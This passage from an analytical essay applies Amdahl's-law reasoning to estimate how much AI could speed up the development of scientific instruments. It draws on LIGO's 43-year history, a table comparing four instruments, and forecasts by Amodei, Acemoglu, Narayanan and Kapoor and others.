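For an instrument that used to take ten years, faster design alone cuts the time to 8.1 years, and speeding up the other stages as well cuts it to 2.8. Even instant design would make the whole project only 1.25 times as fast. Speeding up only fabrication, by a factor of three, would make it 1.36 times as fast.

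A project can't go ten times faster if a tenth or more of its original time stays the same, because that part alone would fill the new schedule. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, puts the wait for a biomedical grant at 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and most proposals need revising and resubmitting before that. One such wait is 10 to 15 percent of a ten-year project.

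Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy applies it to whole fields, guessing that AI could speed up about 90 percent of the work in pure mathematics but only 30 percent in commercial aviation, where prototypes, safety tests and new factories take most of the time. AI could then make pure mathematics at most ten times faster, and commercial aviation at most 1.4 times faster. These shares can change as AI improves, as Duraisamy concedes. Computational imaging, for example, sometimes removes the need to make a part.

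The formula also counts each stage only once, but most teams design, build and test several times. If better designs cut the number of rounds from four to two, fabrication takes half as long even though no single round is faster. An estimate of *s* for fabrication should therefore account for both the length and the number of rounds.

### LIGO from the first report to the first wave

In 1962 two Soviet physicists, Mikhail Gertsenshtein and Vladislav Pustovoit, proposed using an interferometer to detect gravitational waves, but few people in the West noticed. Rainer Weiss of MIT had the same idea independently in the late 1960s, while teaching a course on general relativity. In 1972 he wrote a report that listed the main kinds of noise such a detector would face and estimated the size of each. That year is a reasonable starting date for LIGO, because the report described an instrument that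 somebody could try to build.

Physicists then built prototypes. Robert Forward, a former student of Weber's, had a small interferometer running in California in the early 1970s. Over roughly the next 15 years, other groups built larger ones, including a 10-metre one in Glasgow, a 30-metre one near Munich and a 40-metre one at Caltech. The prototypes let physicists test mirrors, lasers and control systems, but they were far too short to have a realistic chance of detecting a wave. A wave changes an arm's length in proportion to that length, so a 40-metre arm changes by only a hundredth as much as one of LIGO's four-kilometre arms.

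In 1983 Weiss and his colleagues gave the US National Science Foundation a study and cost estimate for a detector several kilometres long. Caltech and MIT began working together the next year. Weiss, Ronald Drever and Kip Thorne led the project jointly but found it hard to agree, so in 1987 it got a single director. The formal proposal followed in December 1989. Some astronomers objected to the price, and it took until 1994 to secure the money, choose the sites, reorganise the management and start building.

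LIGO's buildings, vacuum tubes and most of its first detectors were in place by about 1999. Physicists then spent years tracking down noise. They began collecting data in 2002, reached the planned sensitivity late in 2005, and had found no gravitational waves when they shut the detectors down in 2010.

The 1989 proposal had allowed for this by presenting the first detectors as a step towards better ones in the same vacuum tubes. Physicists designed the better detectors while the first were still running. Engineers then spent about four years installing heavier mirrors, better protection from ground motion and a more powerful laser. The first wave they detected arrived on 14 September 2015, four days before the official start of the upgraded detectors' first observing run. Quanta Magazine puts the time from the start of construction to that detection at more than 20 years.

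The detection came 43 years after Weiss's report. Design took 22 of those years, fabrication took nine (1994 to 1999 and 2010 to 2014) and calibration took 12. Adoption added no time, because about a thousand scientists were already waiting for the data.

About five of the design years went on getting from the proposal to the start of construction. They make up 12 percent of the total, so even if everything else had taken no time at all, LIGO could have arrived only 8.6 times faster. For a less extreme case, suppose AI had made the other 17 design years 20 times faster, and fabrication and calibration three times faster. The total would have been

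17/20 + 5 + 9/3 + 12/3 = 12.9 years

This is a 3.3-fold speed-up, and waiting for approval would have taken nearly two-fifths of the new total. Even this estimate is generous, because physicists spent many of the 17 years building and testing prototypes. A program like Urania could have shortened the search for a layout but not the work on the hardware.

### Four instruments compared

The table divides the histories of four instruments into stages, from the idea to successful use outside the original team or, for LIGO, to the first detection. An asterisk marks a figure that depends on a judgement about where one stage ended and the next began.

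| Instrument | Design | Fabrication | Calibration | Adoption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo's telescope, July 1609 to April 1611 | A few days* | 5.5 months | 15 months* | Part of calibration* | 21 months |
| Scanning tunneling microscope, autumn 1978 to early 1985 | 3 months* | 27 months | 19 months* | 27 months* | 6.3 years |
| Nanopore sequencing, June 1989 to May 2015 | 4.5 years* | 17.3 years* | 3.2 years* | 0.9 years | 26 years |
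| LIGO, 1972 to 2015 | 22 years* | 9 years* | 12 years* | None* | 43 years |

Galileo's design took only days because the Dutch had already invented the telescope. The calibration and adoption of his telescope can't be separated, since the Jesuits checked his discoveries by building their own telescopes. For the scanning tunneling microscope (STM), calibration ends with the silicon image of autumn 1982, which persuaded many experts that the microscope showed atoms.

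If design alone had been 20 times faster, the telescope and the STM would have arrived almost no sooner. Nanopore sequencing would have arrived 1.2 times faster, and LIGO 1.6 times faster if the wait for approval had stayed the same. The shares differ so much between instruments that the imaginary instrument's 20, 40, 25 and 15 percent can't be assumed to be typical. It is better to start from the most similar instrument already built.

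The nanopore figures also show that stage labels can be misleading. The table counts the long search for a pore and an enzyme as fabrication, because the inventors had already decided in the 1990s what kind of parts they needed. The search could just as reasonably be called design, but then making design 20 times faster would appear to speed up the whole project five times instead of 1.2. That would be wrong, because most of the search consisted of slow experiments. The choice of *s* should depend on whether people spent the time thinking, building or waiting, which the name of a stage often doesn't show.

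### When one instrument needs another

If one instrument can't be developed until another exists, the total time is the sum of their development times. Teams can develop independent instruments side by side, and then the total is the time the slower one takes.

Suppose instrument A takes six years, B needs A and then takes four more, and C needs neither and takes seven. All three are ready after ten years, and speeding up C would not change that. If AI makes A three times faster, B is ready after six years and C finishes last, after seven. For a larger group of instruments, the total time is that of the slowest chain in which each instrument needs the one before it.

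The atomic force microscope had to come after the STM, because the first one used an STM to measure how far its tip moved. The Event Horizon Telescope's fast recorders and its system for combining the dishes in Chile did not depend on each other, so separate teams could work on them at the same time. Many cases are in between. LIGO's physicists saved years by designing the second set of detectors while still learning from the first, but they couldn't install the second set until the first had stopped running.

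### Ways to shorten the wait

Where AI doesn't help much, builders can sometimes save time by spending more money or accepting a less capable instrument.

One way to shorten the wait is to build several prototypes at once. Suppose each version of a chip has a one-in-five chance of working, and a run through the factory takes three months. Trying one version at a time takes five runs on average, or 15 months. With five different versions in every run, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, so the average wait falls to about four and a half months. The team then makes 7.4 versions on average instead of five, so it spends about 50 percent more on chips.

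This calculation assumes that the team learns nothing from a failure. If the team can use each failure to improve the next version, building five prototypes at once will probably be worse than building five in a row, because all five will repeat the same mistake. Teams can partly avoid this by building prototypes that test different parts of the problem. The early interferometers tested different parts of the problem for LIGO, although their teams were often competing.

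A smaller instrument is usually quicker to build and much quicker to change. The STM's builders could try a new tip the same night, which was one of several reasons they developed it so fast. But a small version may be unable to make the discovery, as with the 40-metre interferometer. It then saves time only by preventing mistakes in the large one.

Better simulation can replace some of the prototypes. If a simulator catches the faults in two out of four chip designs, it saves six months in the factory. But checking the simulator against real measurements takes time too, and has to happen first. The simulator behind Deep Loop Shaping, the controller for LIGO's mirrors, relied on measurements of the real detector. A team designing a new kind of instrument has no such measurements yet.

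Builders can also pay to avoid queues. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system is AI for drug design. To reach that speed, the company also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept vets and researchers on standby. This means paying for staff and equipment that sometimes sit idle, which few university laboratories can afford.

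### Forecasts of a century in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, so he has a stake in the prediction. His argument depends on new methods and instruments. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half the progress in biology, and he expects AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

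One of his reasons is that the same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. He also notes that many successful projects were small, and that many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s but took about another 25 years to turn it into a way of editing genes.

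The histories of PCR and nanopore sequencing only partly support this. PCR took 17 years and could have come about four years earlier, a 1.3-fold speed-up. Nanopore sequencing took 25 years and could have come perhaps seven years earlier, a 1.4-fold speed-up. A speed-up close to tenfold would have required much faster experiments.

Amodei allows for delays from the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He also thinks that experiments and hardware designs need some "irreducible" number of attempts. He therefore doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, which would require too many things, including the design of microscopes, to go right the first time. The formula supports his doubt, because an instrument that used to take ten years would have to be finished in about five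 weeks, less than half the time of a single run through a chip factory.

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects far less from AI. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a book chapter also called *AI in Science*, quote his 2024 estimate that AI will add at most 0.9 percent to economic output over ten years. He left out any transformation of science because large advances "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". That forecast about science already looks too pessimistic for mathematics, where AI solved many open problems within two years. It could still hold for fields that depend on slow physical work.

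Agrawal and colleagues also report a calculation by the economist Charles Jones that uses the same reasoning as the speed-up formula. Mental work makes up roughly a third of the economy. If machines did all of it instantly, output would rise by only 50 percent, because 1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5. Agrawal and colleagues' own model of science allows larger gains. It multiplies the productivity of four stages, from choosing a question to testing an answer, so improving any one stage raises overall productivity in proportion. The two approaches are consistent if better designs make each test more likely to succeed, because the team then needs fewer tests.

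Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?*, argue that AI could slow scientific progress. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by most measures progress stayed constant or slowed. They think this is partly because scientists can read only so much, so new ideas get overlooked among so many papers. They expect AI to lead to more papers and more errors, and they report that misused machine learning had already caused mistakes in over 600 papers across 30 fields.

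A reader of the essay objected that it judges the AI of mid-2025, while people like Amodei are forecasting much stronger systems. The objection is fair on errors, since better AI should make fewer of them and catch more of other people's. It is less convincing on attention, because a new instrument with a weak first result could go unnoticed among thousands of AI-written papers, although a striking result like the silicon image would probably still stand out. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that better tools keep opening up new fields, which is a reason to use AI to build instruments rather than to write more papers.

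### What scientists report so far

In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41 percent of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, which is consistent with what the formula predicts when only the early stages get faster. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 12 good hypotheses a year and can test ten. If AI triples the number of ideas, the backlog grows by 26 a year instead of two, but the laboratory still gets ten results. The laboratory benefits only if AI also helps it pick better ideas to test.

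Checking AI's output uses up some of the time it saves. According to Hall, 46 percent of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved on checking. Hall also quotes the Stanford data scientist James Zou, who says that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

Scientists' forecasts are more modest than Amodei's. OpenAI asked 250 scientists to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that 72 percent expected AI to bring it at least three years sooner, or at least 1.4 times as fast. Only 21.6 percent expected it seven to ten years sooner, or at least 3.3 times as fast. These scientists had applied for extra access to ChatGPT, so they were probably more enthusiastic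 about AI than most scientists.

Computational fields could gain much more. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes scenarios for how far AI could speed up research. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), puts the speed-up for statistics and computer science at about two times with current AI, and at most 15 or 16 times if AI did every step that isn't physical. By the speed-up formula, a limit of 16 would mean that only about 6 percent of the work can't be sped up. For most instruments, that share is far larger.

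### The stage times behind each position

None of these writers gives times for the stages of an instrument, so the table shows our own estimates for the imaginary ten-year instrument, chosen to fit what they say.

| Position | Design (years) | Fabrication (years) | Calibration (years) | Adoption (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 10.0 |
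| Acemoglu: little change within a decade | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 9.0 |
| Codreanu and colleagues' survey, taken to its extreme: only thinking gets faster | 0.10 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 8.1 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: more errors to check and more papers competing for attention | 0.10 | 4.00 | 3.13 | 3.00 | 10.2 |
| Amodei: tenfold for every instrument | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 1.0 |

In the row for Narayanan and Kapoor, calibration takes a quarter longer than before and adoption takes twice as long. These delays cancel out all the time saved by faster design.

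The last row is the hardest to believe, because fabrication falls from four years to five and a half months. That might be possible for an instrument made from parts already on sale, but not for one that needs a large mirror or several new chips made one after another. Adoption would also have to take only about two months, which is less time than many journals take to review a paper.

But Amodei's forecast could hold even if some instruments don't arrive ten times faster, because he expects most of the important discoveries to be independent of one another, so many teams could work on them at once. Suppose each instrument takes 2.8 years instead of ten, as in the more optimistic of the two worked cases. With enough laboratories and money, biologists could develop as many separate instruments in a decade as they would now in a century. A chain in which each instrument depends on the one before,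 though, would advance only 3.6 times as fast, making about 36 years of progress at the old pace in that decade. Discoveries at the end of long chains could therefore still be decades away.
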